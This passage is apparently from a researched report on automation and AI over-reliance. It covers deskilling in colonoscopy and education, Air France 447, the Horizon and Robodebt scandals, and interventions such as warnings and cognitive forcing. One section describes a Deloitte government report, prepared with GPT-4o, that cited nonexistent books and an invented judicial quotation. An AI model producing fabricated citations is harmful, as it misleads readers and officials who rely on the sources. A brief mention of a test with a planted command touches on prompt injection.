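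### Later studies of endoscopists

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, tested whether any loss of skill persists after endoscopists stop using AI. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is quicker to measure than the adenoma rate because it doesn't need a laboratory.

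| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before, but this doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be close in size to the Polish drop. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were nearly a year and a half further into the study by the last phase, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some deskilling.

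Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), counts against that explanation. It observed one hospital for three years with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. In the rooms without AI, detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates kept improving. The study wasn't randomised, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

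In a reply to letters about their paper, the Polish team described the work as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also calls the finding a signal that still needs confirming. One study found a drop and two found none, so the evidence that AI erodes experienced doctors' detection skills is weak so far.

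### Never acquiring the skill

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. A student learns to solve equations partly by getting stuck and working out why. If a chatbot gives her the answer, she skips that step and may finish more exercises while learning less from them.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which had the same underlying model but gave hints in steps instead of the whole solution.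 All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Correct practice answers, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No clear difference |

The practice figures come from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. A teacher who saw only the practice sessions would have thought both chatbots were a great success. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch".

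The hints are the obvious reason GPT Tutor did no harm, but it also had information that GPT Base lacked. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that the researchers had given GPT Tutor the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. GPT Base had to work out its own answers, which could be wrong. The trial therefore can't show how much of the protection came from withholding answers and how much from having correct ones. GPT Tutor also didn't improve exam results, even though pupils did far better while practising with it.

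Experiments of this kind show what people learn, but only on a small scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use cover far more people but don't usually show what they learned. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) tried to measure learning on that larger scale, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things on the screen.

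After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, college students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graph problems. The gap reached 26.9 per cent after eleven quarters. It was 31.3 per cent among high-school students and 9.0 per cent among middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On placement tests, students sped up on word problems when unsupervised but not when supervised, so they had not simply become quicker at such problems.

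To see whether students were also learning less, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at 6,698 answers from supervised tests, all to questions the platform had assigned at random. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had a 60 per cent chance of being right would have a chance of about 53 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 2 per cent to a 44 per cent fall in the odds.

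On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent instead. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains both results. The rise is strong evidence that students use AI on tests when they can, but it is less clear that AI caused the fall. If students had become worse at reading word problems for some unrelated reason, their supervised scores would have dropped, and chatbots would have hidden the decline on unsupervised tests. The data also don't record which students used AI. FutureEd, an education-policy think tank, notes that the paper had not yet gone through peer review. Three of its authors and one co-author work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

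Working adults can miss out on learning in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz straight afterwards, taken without AI, this group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could easily have been chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, perhaps because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

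### Which ways of using AI preserved learning

In Shen and Tamkin's trial, some people with the assistant learned about as much as people without it. Some of these learners asked the assistant conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, some asked for explanations along with the code, and others had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. These participants scored 65 per cent or more on average. Those who handed over the whole task, or had the assistant fix each error as it came up, scored below 40 per cent. Each category had only a few people, and because participants chose their own approach, the stronger or more curious programmers may have chosen the better ones.

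Other studies have the same difficulty. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, but the help may not be the cause, since people who were already struggling probably asked for it more often. People also asked for help more when it cost them less.

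Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers on Codeforces, a practice site where nothing stops people from using AI. Two programmers can submit the same AI-assisted solution even if one uses AI to supplement practice and the other uses it to replace practice. Yao linked the users to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the contests letting in the first kind of programmer and keeping out the second.

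AI may even help people learn when it points things out and leaves the rest to them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI detection later scored better on quality measures than conventionally trained ones, though it covered only six doctors. A trainee whose screen marks a polyp still has to look at it, and may learn from the marks what polyps look like, whereas GPT Base could give a pupil the answer without her looking at the method.

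### Taking over in time: Air France 447

Someone who has practised a skill for years may still be unable to use it when a system hands back control without warning. Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air-accident investigator, reconstructed the accident in its 2012 final report.

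The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet. The autopilot kept it on course and level, and the autothrust controlled its speed. In their normal mode, the flight-control computers also prevented it from stalling, even if a pilot pulled the stick all the way back. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Shortly after 2.10 a.m. universal time, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received inconsistent readings, so the autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. The co-pilots therefore had to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin for error is narrow, with controls that responded differently from usual and speed readings they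 could not trust.

The standard response was to hold a known nose angle and engine thrust until the readings recovered, which took about a minute. Neither co-pilot called for that procedure. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, but he kept the nose up and the aircraft stalled.

When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling fast with its nose raised, and its instruments were hard to interpret. The stall warning had also become misleading. At very low measured speeds the system rejected its own readings and the alarm stopped, so when the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was correct, the alarm started again. According to the BEA, the crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than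 four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

The crew needed to understand their situation within seconds, but they had little information from the automation, which had flown smoothly until it stopped with no indication of why. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted in 1983, that operators would have to take over in the most abnormal conditions with the least preparation.

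Lack of time was only one cause. The BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. To that extent they had never acquired the skill, partly because the autopilot normally did all the flying at that height. In more than a dozen earlier cases the BEA examined, crews of A330s or similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. A sudden handover was therefore survivable, but it left little margin for a bad first reaction.

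### Whether losing a skill matters

Few people mind that they have become slow at long division, because they nearly always have a calculator. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, make a similar case for medicine and call the change "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need if the AI is missing, faulty or misleading.

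The argument works well if the tool rarely fails. Suppose a doctor's detection rate is 8 points above its original level when AI is on and, because of dependence, 6 points below it when AI is off. Her patients are better off overall unless the AI is off for more than about 57 per cent of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the randomised trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill by using AI on other days. If so, AI adds only 2 points to the original rate, and her patients are worse off overall if it is unavailable for more than a quarter of examinations. These figures take the Polish drop at face value, which favours the critics of AI.

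An average like this is a poor guide when a single failure can be disastrous. Airspeed probes seldom ice over, and automation probably prevents many more accidents than it contributes to, but everyone aboard Flight 447 died after its probes iced over. A skill that most pilots will never need can still be worth keeping if it would prevent a large enough loss.

It also matters whether anyone notices a failure. A calculator's screen goes blank when its battery dies, so the user knows to find another or work on paper. But when a polyp detector misses a polyp, the screen looks the same as when there is no polyp. The doctor gets no signal to fall back on her own skill, and the patient may not find out for years, if ever.

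Losing a skill is harmless only if nobody needs it to judge the tool's output. Someone who types 4,180 into a calculator instead of 418 doesn't need long division to catch the mistake, but she does need a rough idea of how big the answer should be. A programmer who supervises AI-written code needs to be able to find faults in it, and participants who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study had learned least about debugging. If she never learns to debug, she may be unable to tell whether the tool is still reliable enough for her to do without that skill.

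One person in a team may be enough to judge the output, and people can keep up a narrow skill by occasionally practising without the tool. The crew of Flight 447 needed only a narrow skill, not the ability to navigate to Paris by hand. They had to hold a steady nose angle and thrust for about a minute, and to recognise a stall if that went wrong.

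## When an organisation treats its system's output as fact

The co-pilots of Flight 447 could tell that something was wrong, but in a large organisation, the person who acts on a system's output may never see the case behind it. An investigator, a lawyer and a debt collector may each receive the software's figure from someone else, and each may assume that an earlier department checked it, even if none did.

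Extra departments don't guarantee extra checking. Suppose three departments check the same figures. If each checks carefully and catches 70 per cent of errors, about 3 per cent get past all three. If each relaxes because the other two are also checking, and catches only 20 per cent, 51 per cent get through, compared with 30 per cent for one careful department working alone. The 3 per cent is optimistic, because it assumes that the departments check in different ways. If all three use the same faulty database, they will all miss the same errors.

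An organisation can also prevent mistakes from being corrected by giving employees no way to overrule the software. The person affected then has to prove the system wrong, usually without access to its records.

### How discretion moves to the designers

Officials who deal with the public have traditionally had some freedom to decide what a rule means for the person in front of them. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed this in large public agencies, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant and weighs the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official fills in fields on a screen, and the software guides or limits the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides ordinary cases, and the remaining staff mostly maintain it,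 manage the agency or answer questions from the public.

Someone still has to decide what counts as income and whether the form has a field for unusual circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis argue that system analysts and software designers now make many of these choices, which can bind people much as a written rule does, though no legislature voted on them. In a follow-up, Zouridis, Van Eck and Bovens (2020) describe organisations that have stopped relying on human judgement in each individual case.

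The change has benefits. An official can be prejudiced, tired or inconsistent, while software treats identical applications the same way. *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles on the subject, suggests that replacing officials' judgement with technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. Bovens and Zouridis were impressed by how faithfully computers applied the law, but they worried about the designers' unsupervised power and about fairness in difficult cases.

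Automation also changes how mistakes spread. If one official misreads a rule, she harms her own clients, and a colleague may notice that her decisions look odd. If the software's designer misreads it, the software repeats the mistake in every case of that type, and the decisions look consistent. An official who handles a complaint may see only the output of the system that made the decision.

### Horizon: from a shortfall to a prosecution

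The Post Office, a company owned by the British government, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied it. Most branches were run by subpostmasters, self-employed people under contract to the Post Office. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. At the end of an accounting period the subpostmaster counted the cash, and if the total was less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

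Some shortfalls existed only in the software. In the Dalmellington fault, named after a branch in Scotland, the screen froze when a subpostmaster tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. Pressing the key again made Horizon record the transfer four times, so £24,000 that had never existed seemed to be missing.

Horizon gave subpostmasters no option to dispute a shortfall. They could pay it themselves or accept it as a debt, and the Post Office held them responsible for losses they could not explain. Typically, several people then handled the case in turn.

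| Who handled it | What they had | What they tended to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline | The subpostmaster's description and Horizon's figures | The subpostmaster had made a mistake |
| Auditors | A count of the cash and Horizon's figure | The difference was missing money |
| Investigators | The audit and the branch's signed accounts | Someone at the branch had taken the money or hidden the loss |
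| Post Office lawyers | The investigators' file | Horizon's data was sound |
| Criminal court | Horizon's records and often a guilty plea | The computer had been working properly |

All of these people relied on the same figure, so their agreement added little evidence that it was right. The Post Office also brought most of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation claiming to have lost the money also investigated the loss and decided whom to charge.

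The accounting procedure could even lead to an offence. A branch could not start a new period until its accounts balanced, so a subpostmaster who couldn't pay the shortfall sometimes declared cash she didn't have. The Post Office could then prosecute her for false accounting without showing that she had stolen anything.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village Post Office branch in Hampshire, has said that a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had written that he could find no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2007, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

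No one knows exactly how many people Horizon harmed. The Law Gazette counts more than 900 subpostmasters convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, while The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. Many more people lost money or their business without going to court. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found about 10,000 eligible claimants across four compensation schemes, according to Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report*. In June 2026 LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported that the government had warned some claims might remain unsettled after 2026.

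In the terms used earlier, subpostmasters were both the operators and the affected people. Many of them suspected that Horizon was wrong, but the Post Office, as the deployer, treated the system's output as fact and had the power to make them pay for the shortfalls it showed.

### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer record to be used in an English criminal trial only if the side relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* traces the end of this requirement to a 1997 recommendation by the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform. The Post Office had told the Commission that prosecutions might fail on a technicality. Parliament repealed section 69 through the Youth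 Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, as Horizon was spreading through Post Office branches.

Parliament did not replace the rule it repealed. Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that the repeal brought back an older presumption from the common law, the body of law that judges develop through their decisions. Under this presumption, a court assumes that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

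In theory, a defendant only has to raise a real doubt before the prosecution must prove its case on the point. But a subpostmaster had only her own screen and printouts, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs and knew which faults other branches had reported. She could hardly show what had gone wrong without those records, and she didn't know which ones to ask for unless she already had some idea of the fault. Hamilton told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working.

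Applying the presumption also means treating a system's general reliability as evidence about an unusual case. A system that is nearly always right can still be wrong about many of the cases it flags. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 branch accounts showed a shortfall, 10 because of theft and 10 because of an error in Horizon. Horizon would be right about 99.9 per cent of the accounts but wrong about half of those the Post Office investigated.

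It is less clear how many convictions the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case, although it may have influenced courts without being mentioned. Defendants who pleaded guilty, as Hamilton did, had no trial at which to challenge the computer evidence. Section 69 might not have protected defendants well either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, so the law did not require evidence from a computer expert.

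Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption. Under her amendment, courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, who apparently preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases.

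Lord Arbuthnot, who supported the amendment, read out comparisons with other countries that the minister had sent him. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal testing of systems, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in these countries had continued to function. The amendment would not have required prosecutors to prove the reliability of evidence that nobody could reasonably dispute, which addresses part of the worry that led to the repeal of section 69.

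New procedural rules may not be enough. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) for its meeting ten days after the debate list no item on computer evidence. In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because the common law decides that. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, the rules could make prosecutors disclose more about a system but could not abolish the presumption. Criminal rules would also not help someone like Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office sued in civil court. The presumption apparently remained in force in the summer of 2026.

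### Robodebt: how averaging created debts

Horizon's software malfunctioned, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as its designers intended, but their method was wrong. The Department of Human Services created the scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the amount they could receive for that fortnight depended on those earnings. The tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid over a whole year. Robodebt spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

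Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the second half and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
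| Benefit she received per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | She made no claim | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | A$450 |

Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to A$500 minus half of A$900, which is A$50. The calculation therefore shows that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850. She owes nothing, because she earned no money while receiving the benefit.

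Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits do not have steady earnings, as Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the royal commission into the scheme, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation). Students are a clear example, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

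A difference between tax records and reported earnings was a reasonable ground for asking questions. Before Robodebt, compliance officers followed up such differences and could ask employers for fortnightly figures. Robodebt largely replaced that work with a letter telling recipients to confirm or correct their income. If they didn't reply, or no longer had their payslips, the department could use their average fortnightly income. Some debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), so people had to find evidence several years old.

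The department had much stronger powers to obtain an employer's records than most recipients did. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department treated their silence as grounds for averaging their income, even though it was not evidence of what they had earned.

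*Accountability and justice*, a report by an Australian Senate committee, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher number of victims, more than 500,000.

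The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. That month it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued. In 2020 it settled a class action and, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, decided to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. It refunded the money it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

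### Faults, reliance and concealment

Excessive trust in a computer was only part of each scandal. The system or method was faulty, some people relied on it when they should have checked, and others kept their doubts from the people who needed to hear them.

Horizon's code was partly at fault. Some shortfalls may have been real or caused by ordinary mistakes at the branch, but the accounts alone did not show which. In Robodebt, a programmer who checked the code against its specification might have found nothing wrong. Finding the error required someone who knew how benefits worked and could ask whether the averaged income matched what people actually earned each fortnight.

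Misplaced reliance is easiest to see among people who had only the system's output and the organisation's assurances. A helpline worker who believed Horizon was reliable might well have blamed the subpostmaster. But if callers kept reporting losses they could not explain, even she had a warning sign. The Post Office had enough of these reports to compare branches, while each subpostmaster knew mainly about her own. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, admits that the organisation did not listen to postmasters.

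The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that the Post Office had maintained that losses were real and Horizon's data "wholly reliable". According to the BBC's *Five things we now know about the Post Office scandal*, Williams concluded that people at the Post Office knew, or should at least have known, that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors. Someone who should have known but didn't may have over-relied on the system, while someone who knew and still told a court that it was reliable was concealing a problem. Williams was satisfied that a number of Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew about bugs in the version introduced in 2010.

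The Post Office also had a strong interest in defending Horizon. If Horizon's figures were unreliable, so were past convictions and the debts the Post Office had collected. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that the system was to blame. By then, more evidence of faults might have made some managers defend Horizon harder.

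Before Robodebt began, government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with welfare law. The proposal that went to cabinet the following year mentioned neither averaging nor the need to change the law, so ministers who relied on it would not have learned of the most important objection. From 2017 a tribunal repeatedly ruled against debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal, which avoided a more public ruling on the whole scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft.

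The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface reproduced by Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). People who kept using such a method despite legal advice may have done so because they wanted the savings it promised, not because they believed every debt was correct.

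This limits what the two cases prove about over-reliance. An official who believes a false debt is real and one who doubts it can send the same letter, so the number of victims doesn't measure how many officials trusted the system. The remedies also differ, since training might help an investigator who trusts a computer too much but won't make a manager disclose an error he wants to hide. Similarly, Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports the Ministry of Justice's warning about Horizon that new rules of evidence would not fix deliberate failures to disclose evidence.

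But concealment worked partly because others relied on what they were told. If courts had routinely asked for Horizon's error records, or cabinet had asked for the legal advice on averaging, a few people would have found it harder to hide their doubts. The cases are good evidence that an organisation can turn one faulty method into thousands of false accusations but, like news stories about stranded drivers, they can't show how often this happens.

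### Deloitte's report with invented sources

In a smaller case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report in July 2025 that contained errors and had been prepared using generative AI. There is no sign that anyone knew of the errors beforehand. The department had commissioned the report from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. It examined the computer system behind penalties for jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations, such as attending appointments.

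Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book that did not exist. The supposed author was a real colleague of his who worked in a different field. The report also attributed an invented quotation to the judge in Amato's case, which had helped to end Robodebt. Language models can produce convincing references to works that don't exist because they can generate text that looks like a citation without looking anything up.

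A corrected version appeared in October 2025, with 127 references instead of 141. It added a disclosure that the work had involved GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It did not publicly confirm that the AI had caused the errors, though invented books and quotations are typical of such models.

At five minutes each, someone could have looked up all 141 references in less than 12 hours. Deloitte could have done this before delivering the report, and so could the department before publishing it. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, but Rudge argued that readers could no longer trust recommendations with such a foundation.

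## Which measures reduce over-reliance

An organisation that wants its staff to catch errors like the invented references in Deloitte's report can warn them about errors, change how the system presents its advice, train them, or make them answer for their decisions.

Measures meant to reduce over-reliance often fail. Raees and Papangelis counted seven experiments in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse, and six with no explicit effect. In many experiments, researchers report only how much wrong advice people followed, so a measure that makes people distrust all advice can look successful.

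### Why a general warning is weak

The easiest measure to add is a notice that the system can make mistakes, like the line under many chatbots' answers. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test of several stronger instructions. In the test, 144 students flew a simulation like the one in her 1999 experiment, alone or in pairs. They all knew that the automated aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

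The researchers told one group of students that they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges, and told another that they must. They told a third group to check and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

| Instruction | False recommendations followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 (64%) |
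| You must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check, plus an explanation of the errors | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the third group did reliably better than the others. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member made no significant difference, and nothing reduced omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a much-cited 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is slightly more hopeful, since the explanation cut commission errors by about a third.

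Every student had heard the general warning, so the experiment can't show that such a warning is useless. But doubting the aid was clearly not enough to prevent over-reliance. Students in the 1999 experiment believed that about 82 per cent of the aid's recommendations were right, when 94 per cent were, and they still followed most of the false ones.

A general warning is weak because it applies to the system as a whole, while the user has to decide whether to check a particular answer. For the operator in the earlier example, checking is worthwhile only where the error rate is above 5 per cent. If the system is wrong 4 per cent of the time, a warning that it sometimes errs gives her no reason to check anything.

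Now suppose she learns that errors cluster in one recognisable tenth of cases, where the system is wrong 22 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent elsewhere. The overall error rate is still 4 per cent, but she can check only the 100 risky cases in every 1,000. If she does, uncaught errors fall from 40 to about 22 per 1,000, and her average cost falls from 20 to about 13 per case.

Some warnings change behaviour. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes a study by Kupfer and colleagues (2023) in which people selecting job candidates checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly after reading about its possible errors. In that study, more thorough checking was associated with better decisions. A notice that appears every time may lose its effect, though, as permission requests seemed to in Anthropic's test with a planted command.

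### Answering before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before seeing a system's advice can compare the advice with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two other ways of making people think, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

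In one forcing design, participants answered alone and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In the second, they had to click to see the advice, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants either saw the advice and an explanation immediately or had no AI. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
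|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but participants without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. When the whole decision was counted, including the choice of replacement, the share of wrong advice that people followed fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

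Forcing also barely improved overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, we can roughly estimate that people given right advice picked the right ingredient 72 per cent of the time when they saw the advice at once and 67 per cent of the time under the forcing designs. This suggests that rejecting more right advice offset most of the gain from following less wrong advice. An organisation would therefore want forcing mainly where following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one.

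The results also don't single out answering first, since the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people liked forcing designs only slightly less on average than ordinary ones, though the study is often cited for showing that people dislike them. Asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, participants gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones 3.78, which is not a significant difference. They did find the forcing designs more complex. Participants who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Participants were doing a 15-minute task for $2.50, and a radiologist who had to wait 30 seconds for every image might mind much more.

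When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but did not clearly raise it among the rest. Both groups got better at picking the ingredient.

Romeo and Conti describe a similar trade-off in medicine. In a study by Cabitza and colleagues, readers who saw the AI's opinion first made more accurate diagnoses, but its errors influenced them more. Readers who answered first sometimes clung to their own view, or later trusted the AI too much because it had agreed with them.

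*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies cognitive forcing functions to AI writing tools, where the user reviews a plan before the AI carries it out. It notes that too much friction can increase mental load and worsen performance. There still seems to be no direct test of having users answer before they see a current language model's answer.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

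*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help users spot an AI's faulty reasoning, as designers had hoped, using product reviews as well as the law-school questions mentioned earlier. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. This reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, so people given explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

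Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether explanations reduce over-reliance depends on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. Their participants had to say which exit a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, which a person can trace almost as fast as she can read an explanation. On hard mazes, where tracing takes a long time but following a route the AI has highlighted is quick, explanations reduced over-reliance. The benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to follow.

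These findings are compatible. Someone reading an AI's reasons for its answer to a law-school question still has to work through the question to judge the reasons. A highlighted route nearly proves the answer correct, because anyone can see whether it reaches the exit.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Very simple explanations could mislead people, and complex ones could overload them. In one study of mammograms, heat maps showing which areas had influenced the AI's assessment helped radiologists only when the AI was right, and encouraged them to diagnose too much when it was wrong. The review left out conference papers, including the one by Bansal and colleagues, so it missed much of the field's work.

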